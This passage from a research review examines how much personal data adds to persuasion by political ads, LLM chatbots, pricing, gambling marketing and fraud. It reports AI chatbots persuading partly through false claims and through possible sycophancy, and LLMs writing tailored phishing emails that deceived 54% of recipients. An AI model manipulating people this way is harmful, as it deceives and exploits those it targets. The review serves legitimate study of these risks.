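The experiments most favourable to microtargeting used personality. Simchon and colleagues took ten political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to score how well the text of each would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a trait that includes a liking for novelty and self-examination. Participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and completed a questionnaire measuring their own openness. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people, participants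 rated advertisements as more persuasive the more closely they matched their own level of openness.

The researchers then asked two OpenAI models to rewrite advertisements for readers high or low in openness. With GPT-3, the effect of matching fell just short of statistical significance. With ChatGPT, it was significant but less than half as large as with the original advertisements. Simchon and colleagues also simulated 100,000 readers. Going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more of them, and going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more. Close elections have been decided by less than 2.5% of voters. However, the simulation counted a reader as persuaded when the rating passed the midpoint of the scale. The researchers did not measure whether real readers changed their minds about a policy or a candidate.

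Carrella and colleagues used the same pool of advertisements in three further studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people. Targeted advertisements scored 2.68, 2.74 and 2.84 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.47, 2.59 and 2.65 for non-targeted ones. Some targeted advertisements came with a pop-up warning that the text seemed to be written in a style tailored to the reader. The warning lowered scores by 0.02 to 0.08 points, too little to matter in practice.

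The matched advertisements kept their advantage despite the warning, which should have removed it if manipulation has to be hidden. Disclosure therefore seems a poor substitute for withholding the data, at least when people don't mind where the data came from. These participants knew that the information came from surveys they had answered on the same platform, and Carrella and colleagues note that people object more to data that a company has inferred or has collected on other websites.

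### Why the results disagree

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Carrella and colleagues recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, and their non-targeted advertisements did not suit the reader, so they measured the difference between a message that suits the reader and one that does not. A campaign without personal data would instead send everyone its best general message. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment included both comparisons. The tailored messages beat the wrongly tailored ones by 1.7 points but lost to the untailored ones by 1.4. Both average differences could be due to chance, but a researcher who had left out the untailored message would have concluded that personal data probably helps.

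The studies also measured different outcomes. Coppock, Tappin, Hackenburg, Argyle and their colleagues asked people about the candidate or the policy, while the personality studies asked people to rate the advertisement. Critics of such ratings argue that a group may find a message persuasive without being moved by it. Carrella and colleagues defend the ratings by citing research on anti-vaping advertisements, in which higher initial ratings were associated with less interest in vaping much later. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. That correlation leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained, so a gain of 0.2 points in ratings could correspond to a very small change of mind.

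Party, age and religion are easy to obtain but reveal little about what a person finds moving. Personality may reveal more. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) cites seven experiments by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to personality did better than generic ones, including on politics. Most of this evidence is again ratings, although people were sometimes also willing to pay more for a product.

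Xu and colleagues' own experiments show how matching a message to the reader's personality can backfire. They had GPT-4 write advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination, aimed at Chinese readers high or low in openness or conscientiousness. In the first study, matching worked for only one of the four combinations of trait and subject. For readers high in openness, GPT-4 called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about what it did. The version for readers low in openness listed health data, calls and payments, and readers in general preferred it. In a second study, the researchers fixed the product's main features in the prompt and let only the style vary, and matching then worked for several traits and subjects. Perhaps GPT-4's tailored political messages did worse than the untailored ones because they too gave up strong arguments to suit the reader.

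### More recent tests

In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested tailored messages on a topic where tailoring was likely to help, because people disagree about which climate policies they like. In March 2025 they asked a representative British sample to choose between pairs of climate messages assembled at random from interchangeable parts. They used the answers to combine the most popular parts into one broad message, and to train a model that assembled a tailored message for each person. In a new sample, support for net-zero policies was 42% in the control group and 52% among people who saw the broad message. The tailored messages did better than the broad one only among people who already favoured climate action.

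But individual data was more useful for turning people against climate policy than for winning their support. Support fell more among people shown messages the model predicted they would dislike than it rose among people shown messages it predicted they would like. An opponent of climate policy could therefore gain more from the same data than a supporter could.

Campaigns to discourage people from voting may work in a similar way, using personal data mainly to decide whom to reach. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) reports that such campaigns probably have some effect. Advertising meant to raise turnout among some voters and lower it among others seems to have less effect. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded from a field experiment that even large digital campaigns in presidential elections probably have modest effects of this kind.

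In the closest recent test with money at stake, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans short appeals from cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a quite different person. In one study of 658 people, appeals written for the wrong kind of reader did worse, and in another of 642, appeals written for the right kind did better. Neither result appeared in both studies, as one would expect if the true effect is small. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still described the research on tailored messages as divided, with large studies finding little advantage over a strong generic prompt.

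### From the first attribute to the ninth

The experiments agree more closely that a campaign gains little or nothing by tailoring messages to more than one attribute. In Tappin and colleagues' test, using one attribute did as well as using four. In Hackenburg and Margetts's, messages tailored to one attribute did about as well as messages tailored to nine. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points on average, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Even if that figure is exactly right, going from one attribute to nine would add about one point, which is less than the average gap by which the tailored messages trailed the untailored ones.

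One likely reason is that the attributes are substitutes, since a voter's party already reveals a good deal about ideology, religion and moral values.

A campaign also has to learn how to use each new fact about a person. One yes-or-no attribute divides 23,000 test participants into two groups of about 11,500. Nine divide them into 512 groups of about 45, and each group must be split again among the advertisements being tested. A statistical model can use data from similar groups, but when an advertisement moves opinion by only a point or two, testing on 45 people shows almost nothing about which one works best for them. The ninth attribute may therefore be useless because the campaign knows too little about how people in each group respond, and a campaign that could test its messages on millions of people might find a use for it.

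Such a campaign might do even better by using the tests to find a stronger message for everyone. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that campaigners are bad at setting aside their own reactions when judging how an advertisement will affect people unlike them, and so probably overlook many of their more persuasive advertisements.

The curve sometimes flattens later. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* describes messages meant to get people to choose efficient light bulbs. Targeting with the ten most useful facts about each person lowered the average energy intensity of the chosen bulbs from 1.87, under the best single message, to 1.86. Targeting with twenty facts lowered it from 1.88 to 1.84, so the second ten facts appear to have helped more than the first ten. A company selling light bulbs can also see who bought which bulb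 and keep improving its targeting. Political campaigns rarely get such reliable information about how people vote, as Rand points out in MIT News.

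## Does personal data make a conversing AI more persuasive?

A chatbot can use personal data in each new reply to a person, so such data might help chatbots more than it helped the writers of one-way political messages.

### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

The best-known evidence for a large effect is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people in the United States debated in writing for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers picked the question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and told each participant which side to argue. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, which the participant had given in a survey. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from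 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

Participants had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with the six facts rather than a human. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%. The same result looks smaller in other units. When GPT-4 and a human debater differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, and its average lead was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

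The 81.2% is relative to human debaters who had no personal information, so it combines the effect of the six facts with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human debater's, a lead that could be due to chance. The facts therefore raised GPT-4's own odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219). This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with 150 people debating each version. Human debaters who saw the six facts did no better than those who didn't, although they had only a few minutes to read them and write.

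Few studies at the time had tested personalization this way. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders. Only one involved personalization, and it came from these debates.

### Three ways of using the data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personalization on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

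The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways. In the simplest, they put the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models further on successful earlier conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine other facts, such as age, education, political party and trust in AI. In the most elaborate, they trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, this model scored 12 or 20 possible replies, with or without the personal data, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one.

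That last method is the fairest test of what an optimizer could do with personal data, because the scoring model was trained on 56,283 conversations whose results the researchers had measured. GPT-4 had no such training when it wrote tailored political messages.

Across all methods and experiments, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. The table compares this with other changes the researchers tested.

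| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adding personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with the scoring model (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | 3.50 |

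The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Some of the other gains also depend on the model. The scoring model added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

Telling a model to argue with facts doesn't always make it more persuasive either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave that instruction to seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT much less persuasive. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised support for its side by 17.1 points with a plain prompt and by 12.7 points when told to use facts. The effect of an instruction to use personal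 data could vary just as much between models, so an average gain of 0.43 points doesn't rule out a larger gain for a particular model.

### Why both results can be right

GPT-4 had much less room to persuade in the debates, because Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. Debating also tended to push participants further toward the side they had been told to argue, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal data. GPT-4 without personal data was therefore a weak persuader, and easy to improve on by adding that data.

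A debater with room for only about five sentences has to choose its arguments carefully, and knowing the opponent's age or politics may help. Salvi and colleagues found no real difference in writing style between GPT-4's tailored and untailored texts. They suspect that the six facts about the opponent changed which issues GPT-4 raised.

The later chatbots could raise more issues. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. A chatbot that makes that many claims has a fair chance of including one that persuades a particular person, even if it can't predict which. Long replies would then substitute for personal data. This is plausible but unproven, and testing it would require an experiment that varied both the length of the replies and the personal data given to the chatbot.

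The comparison group matters as much in conversations as in one-way messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant talked with a chatbot that tailored its answers to their political preferences. A later analysis of those conversations identified personalization as the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment that included an untailored chatbot, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between it and the tailored one.

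In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, tailoring made a chatbot less persuasive. They asked 407 people whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants first read a recommendation from experts and then talked with an assistant, built on GPT-5.4, that argued against it. One version told participants it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and then drew analogies from them. Another was friendly and used praise and emojis. Both were less persuasive than a plain version, and a version that combined the two was no more persuasive than the plain one.

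All the versions used the same prewritten arguments, so tailoring can't have reduced persuasion by displacing stronger arguments, as it seems to have done in GPT-4's smartwatch advertisements. Perhaps the announcement put people off, or the analogies made the arguments harder to follow. The plain assistant was also already persuasive without tailoring. With every version, most of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

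### What gave AI its lead over expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent AI models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues themselves, could prepare for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers, who came from a British fundraising firm.

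The researchers then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, it had sent about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With them, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. The number of accurate claims explained less, 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too.

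This suggests that AI's advantage comes mainly from the amount of argument it presents. The slower version had at least as much information about the person as the fast one, but it moved opinion 4.2 points less. That difference is nearly ten times the average gain from personal data in the 2025 experiments.

In another of these experiments, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation could achieve, which draws on knowledge about the charity rather than about the donor.

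When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What the chat reveals by itself

The untailored chatbots in these trials could use everything participants wrote, so the 0.43 points measure only what stored data adds to what the chat already reveals, not the total persuasive effect of individual data.

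The full value of personal data is harder to estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a short written message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Smaller experiments by Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage. Some of this gain may come from fitting answers to the person's objections, but a conversation also lets the chatbot make more arguments and keeps the person's attention longer.

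Other results suggest that learning about the person contributes only a little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues told some chatbots to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the other person's views at length before arguing, and told others to appeal to the person's own moral values. Both did worse than chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible. In the 2026 experiments, the slowed-down AI lost its advantage even though it exchanged about as many messages with each person as the fast one (6.4 rounds against 6.5) and so had about as many replies to learn from.

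None of this evidence shows how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on what people reveal as they talk. The obvious experiment, giving each participant replies that the chatbot had written for somebody else, would produce conversations that made no sense. In practice, emptying the customer's file would probably do little to make the lender's chatbot less persuasive in any one argument with her, as long as it could still read her answers.

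### Chatbots that remember

Personal data could matter more when a person talks with a chatbot every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people had five daily conversations about their relationships. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. For another, it received a summary of the earlier sessions. For the rest, it received a profile based on a survey of about 26 minutes on the person's life, habits and personality. The chatbot gave advice and did not promote a position, so the trial measured the side effects of stored data rather than its deliberate use to persuade.

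Participants noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on the main outcomes. They felt closer to the chatbot over the days, at the same rate in all three groups. In a final task, the chatbot suggested uses for a household item, some of them impossible. People who had talked with a personalized chatbot accepted no more of the impossible uses than other participants did. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed smaller ones.

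On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group with the plain chatbot, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them before they know it. However, the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so it differed from the plain one only in its instructions on how to personalize. The wording of those instructions may explain the result. People in every group later became more willing to follow advice, and this increase was fastest among those whose chatbot had the survey profile.

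Some exploratory results point the other way. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions in the final task than people with the plain chatbot. They also revealed more about themselves as the week went on, averaging about 3.3 pieces of personal information per session, compared with 3.0 for the plain chatbot. Another trial would need to test whether these results hold, because the researchers looked at many outcomes without correcting these particular tests for the number of comparisons, and the difference in average disclosure fell just short of significance.

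If the effect on disclosure is real, memory could slowly increase a chatbot's power even if it adds little to any one conversation. This would be Calo's disclosure ratcheting, although nobody would need to have planned it. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which memory of past chats made people more likely to see a chatbot as a friend than as a tool, but didn't make it more appealing or change their social and emotional health.

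Memory might also make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell people what they want to hear. A chatbot with memory can fit its advice to something a user said weeks ago, as well as to the opinions she expresses or hints at in the current conversation. Akbulut and colleagues raise this possibility, but their trial didn't test it. They cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. Those experiments didn't test the effect of memory, so they explain why a link between memory and sycophancy would matter but don't show that there is one.

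Persuasion trials are badly suited to finding such a link because they measure how far people move toward a position the researchers chose. A chatbot that confirms what a user already believes would appear to have no effect.

### Small sums and hidden signals

Donations are a stricter test of persuasion than ratings, and the evidence that tailoring an appeal increases them is mixed. Caffier and colleagues found that a tailored post received 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Another study used the same GPT-4.5 posts and found no gain from tailoring. The only new posts in Caffier and colleagues' study were written by humans addressing people like themselves. Readers also rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as almost exactly equally persuasive, so the extra donations are weak evidence that the model made good use of the data.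 Both studies tested one-way messages rather than conversations. Caffier and colleagues cite an experiment in which personalized conversations with a chatbot raised donations, but its comparison group had talked about an unrelated topic, so the effect of personalization can't be isolated.

People may find a chatbot more persuasive when it has data they don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In half of the conversations, the model received readings of their heart rate and pupil size at every turn. Participants learned this only after the second conversation. Before then, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't.

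The readings were also associated with an extra opinion shift of 0.57 points on the seven-point scale across all four conversations (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and in 12 of 46 without them. This effect is much larger than those of age, party or a survey profile. Such signals could plausibly be more useful than a file about a person, because they can reveal reactions the person never puts into words and so overlap less with what the chat reveals.

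But the chatbot with the readings also had extra instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt to it. It asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which alone might have made it more convincing. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs that the model was adapting to emotion in 15% of cases when it had only the instructions, and in nearly all cases when it also had the readings. The readings changed what it wrote, but this doesn't show that they gave it accurate information about the person. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heartbeat. The study had only 24 participants, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

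### Longer histories and costlier choices

These trials used much less personal data than an assistant can collect, mostly a handful of demographic facts, a stated opinion or a few days of conversation on set topics. Akbulut and colleagues list email archives, browsing history, calendars and traits that a model infers among the sources they didn't try. None of the trials gave a chatbot months of intimate history, like the chats in which the lender's customer wrote that he dreaded asking his brother for money. A persuader may learn much more from a fact like that than from a person's age or party.

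The stakes were also low. Participants changed a rating, judged a fictional city's budget, or gave away at most a pound. Taking out a loan or leaving a partner matters far more, and it isn't clear how the value of personal data would change with the stakes. People may resist harder when they have more to lose, but someone already close to a decision may need only one well-chosen appeal.

The researchers also decided who would talk to the chatbot, when, and about what, so personal data could change only the words of the conversation. The lender also uses its files to choose whom to contact and when, and a trial that pays everyone to take part can't measure the effect of that choice.

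## Does personal data buy more in selling, pricing and fraud than in politics?

The lender can use a customer's file to decide what to say to her, whether to approach her, and what interest rate to offer. The experiments on political messages and chatbots mostly measured the gains from tailoring the words, which were usually small. The file can make the other two decisions more profitable even when everyone responds best to the same words.

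Suppose a lender sells loans by phone. Each call costs £5, and each extra loan earns £100. Half the customers on its list are behind on their bills. Calls win 9 extra loans per 100 customers in that group and 1 per 100 among the rest. For every 100 customers on the list, calling everyone brings in £500 and costs £500. If the lender has files showing who is behind, it can call only those 50, which brings in £450 and costs £250, leaving it £200 better off.

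Personal data is more useful still in setting prices, because the best price differs whenever people value the product differently, whereas the best message is often the same for nearly everybody. Suppose a subscription costs nothing to supply, and half of a firm's customers would pay up to £10 a month for it and the other half up to £20. A single price earns an average of £10 per customer, whether the firm charges £10 and sells to everyone or charges £20 and sells to half. If the firm knows the most each customer would pay, it can charge them that and earn an average of £15. In practice the firm can only guess what each customer would pay, and customers who dislike the price may go to a competitor.

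### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence from selling is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which describes three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers used a single page each person had liked as a sign of it. Liking the science-fiction series "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

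In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women advertisements written for either extraverts or introverts. Women who saw advertisements that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw mismatched ones. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached, calculated from the campaign's totals.

| | Introverts | Extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
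| Advertisements for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

A retailer with no data would have done best to show everyone the advertisements for introverts, which produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women overall. Matching advertisements to personality produced 15.1. Matching therefore beat mismatching by 54%, but it beat the best single set of advertisements by only about 11%, or 1.5 purchases per 100,000 women, and chance alone could explain that gap.

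The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, with one advertisement written for each group. Among the less open, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the advertisement written for them, compared with 0.41% after seeing the other. The advertisement for less open people also did at least as well among the more open, 0.54% of whom installed the app after seeing it, compared with 0.48% after seeing the one written for them. The app's makers could therefore have shown everyone the advertisement for less open people without losing installs.

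Personality was more useful here for choosing whom to approach. With that advertisement, each installation cost $1.38 among less open people and $1.76 among more open ones. An advertiser that spent its whole budget on the less open group would have gotten about 12% more installations than one that split the money equally, if the cost per installation had stayed the same at the larger scale. However, these campaigns had no comparison group that saw no advertisements, so we can't tell from the figures how many people would have installed the app or bought the cosmetics anyway.

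In the third campaign, Matz and colleagues advertised a game with one message for the whole audience. Players of similar games were introverted on average, so the researchers replaced the company's "Ready? FIRE!" with an invitation to wind down after a hard day. Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The company needed to know what its audience was like on average, but not how one player differed from another.

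The researchers call their estimates conservative because they used only one liked page per person, and a full browsing history would reveal more. But they picked pages associated with unusually high or low personality scores, and matching a message to personality probably matters less for the many people near the middle.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's software determined which members of each audience saw each advertisement, and it selects people who are likely to respond. The groups being compared may therefore have differed in more than the advertisement they saw. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can threaten the validity of field studies but thought it unlikely to explain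 their pattern of results.

The later paper *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows that the threat is general and persists even in the tools that platforms provide for comparing two advertisements. It imagines a landscaper testing one advertisement about beautiful gardens against another about saving water. The platform first divides users at random, but then shows the water advertisement mostly to people who comment on nature photographs and the beauty one mostly to people interested in crafts. If the nature photography group already likes the landscaper more, the water advertisement will appear to be better written than it is. The error can be large enough to make the worse advertisement seem to win, and the landscaper can't correct it because the platform doesn't disclose how it chose the viewers.

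If this happened to the beauty retailer, personal data still helped to sell the cosmetics. But it helped because Facebook used everything it knew about its users to choose the audience, not because the wording was matched to a single liked page.

### A gambler's file

A betting company's most profitable marketing target may be someone who can't stop gambling. A British man known in court as RTM opened an account with Sky Betting and Gaming in April 2017. He had a gambling problem at the time, which he overcame by early 2019. The Guardian reported that he lost £46,000, that the company sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, and that he often deposited money as a direct result of them. According to Computer Weekly, the company held about 500 constantly updated behavioural data points on each person it tracked, and had profiled him as a potentially very high-value gambler.

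RTM sued, and in January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner and later ticked boxes agreeing to the company's terms. The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, accepted that he had wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. But she held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so his consent was not good enough to make the company's use of his data lawful.

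The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026 on all five of the company's grounds, holding in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) that the test of consent is "objective, not subjective". A company has to show that the customer clearly signalled agreement, and that the agreement was free, specific, informed and unambiguous when judged from the outside. It does not have to show what the customer was thinking. Lord Justice Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, objected that the High Court's test would leave businesses unable to tell when a customer's consent was good enough.

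The company and the ICO had proposed a compromise under which a gambling problem would count if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected this as a test of consent, but suggested that using a person's data in those circumstances might still break the separate rule that processing must be fair. RTM's claims about fairness and data minimization remain undecided. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists an application on issues including whether consent has a subjective element. The court granted permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026.

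According to the judgment, the evidence was that the company built its customer profiles mainly from customers' transactions, although the High Court had treated cookies as a source for the personalized marketing RTM received. A betting company can't take bets without seeing them, so blocking cookies would have left most of such a profile intact.

The same transactions could also reveal that a customer needs protection. Making the company delete its betting records sooner might weaken its marketing, but could also prevent it from noticing that someone was losing control. A ban on marketing to customers whose bets show signs of a problem would avoid this, because it limits what the company does with the information. The company's own lawyer accepted part of the principle behind such a ban, agreeing that a gambling firm can't claim a legitimate interest in marketing to someone it has grounds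 to know is a problem gambler.

The case does not show how much the data added to RTM's losses. The High Court postponed the question of compensation, and nobody knows how much he would have lost with the same free bets as every other customer, or with no free bets.

### Charging each customer a different price

Economists have measured the value of data more precisely in pricing. Shiller (2020), in *Approximating Purchase Propensities and Reservation Prices from Broad Consumer Tracking*, used Americans' web browsing records from 2006 to estimate what each household would have paid for Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post. Prices based on browsing histories would have raised profit by about 13% over the best single price, compared with about 0.25% for prices based on demographic facts such as age and income.

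These are simulations, and Netflix never charged such prices. But the contrast between demographic and browsing data matters, because most of the political experiments used demographic facts. Someone's age reveals little about what she would pay for films by post. The websites she visits are more informative because they show how she spends her evenings.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) tested prices at ZipRecruiter, a website where firms advertise jobs, which had been charging small firms $99 a month. They quoted new customers random prices between $19 and $399, used the results to predict how different kinds of firms would respond, and checked the predictions in a second experiment. They estimated that the best single price would raise profit by 55%, and that personalized prices would raise it a further 19% above that.

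So nearly two thirds of the total improvement came from learning that customers in general would pay more, which is population knowledge. The 19% is the value of the individual data, and it came largely from what firms told ZipRecruiter about themselves when they registered.

More than 60% of the customers would have paid less under personalized prices than under the best single price. The rest would have paid more, and their losses would have outweighed the others' gains. Some people will still prefer this result if the customers who pay more are large firms and those who pay less are struggling ones. Dubé and Misra also found in simulations that giving the seller more detailed data sometimes helped customers overall, because it lowered enough prices.

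It is harder to establish how many shops set prices this way. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described firms that sell pricing tools that can use a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements. This shows that the tools exist, but not how often retailers use them to charge different people different prices. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative found that the grocery service Instacart was showing shoppers different prices for the same item in the same shop at the same time, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said the differences came from random tests that used no personal data, and it ended the tests that month.

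Random price tests can still matter to a privacy regulator, because a firm that wants to personalize prices must first learn how different kinds of customers respond. ZipRecruiter's random prices provided that information.

Since November 2025, New York law has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In the experiments by Carrella and colleagues, a similar warning barely weakened matched political advertisements. A price notice could do more, because a shopper who sees it can compare prices elsewhere. But the notice doesn't show what other people are paying, so she can't tell whether her data raised or lowered the price.

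### Messages from fraudsters

The largest measured gains from personal data are in fraud. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that AI tailored to the recipient without human help got 54%, the same as emails by human experts.

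The increase from 12% to 54% is far larger than any in the political experiments. Part of the reason is that the recipient of a fraudulent email has to decide whether the sender is genuine, and his knowing something about her looks like evidence that he is. A voter weighs a political argument on its merits, which don't change because the writer knows her age.

But the generic email was a weak comparison, just as the mismatched advertisement was in the beauty retailer's case. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on simulated phishing emails sent to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. None of the messages compared here was tailored to the individual, yet fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on the least effective one and about 31% on the most effective. If an untailored message can get 31% of people to click,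 individual data may add closer to 20 percentage points than 40, although the two studies involved different people, so comparing them can't establish the figure.

Heiding and Lermen (2025) later sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. These emails were aimed at older people in general, and their click rate was close to that of the generic emails in the earlier experiment. A click is only the first step of a fraud, so none of these percentages measures how many people would have lost money.

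### When better knowledge starts to harm the customer

An optimizer that knows more about people can also serve them better, for example when a shop recommends something a customer turns out to love. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, use a mathematical model to work out when this knowledge helps people and when it harms them.

In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, and she slowly learns from experience how good each product is. Some products have features that make them seem better than they are, which the economists call glossiness. A loan with a low introductory rate is glossy until the rate rises. A platform with enough data on how earlier users behaved can tell a glossy product from a good one at the start, when the user can't.

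How the platform uses this knowledge depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, a bad product soon disappoints the user and she stops paying for it, so the platform earns more by steering her to good products, and the data helps her. If the gloss lasts, the platform can profit from a bad product for a long time, and it uses the same data to pick the products whose flaws she will take longest to notice. A larger range of products makes this worse, because it contains more bad products with lasting gloss.

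More data can therefore help customers at first and harm them later, even if the platform's goal never changes. An early system might learn only which loans customers complain about within a month, and stop offering them. With several years of records, it could also learn which loans people regret only after paying most of the interest, and offer those instead.

The model is theoretical and includes no estimate of how common lasting gloss is in real markets. Limiting the data held on each person would not remove the risk it identifies, because a new customer who shares nothing about herself can still be offered the loan that earlier borrowers took longest to regret.

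### What another fact is worth

The table shows gains over the best available alternative that used no individual data, except for fraud, where it shows gains over a weak generic message.

| Use of the data | Setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| What to say | Beauty retailer (Matz and colleagues) | 11% more purchases, possibly by chance |
| What to say | Crossword app (Matz and colleagues) | None |
| What to say | Fraudulent emails (Heiding and colleagues) | 54% clicked instead of 12% |
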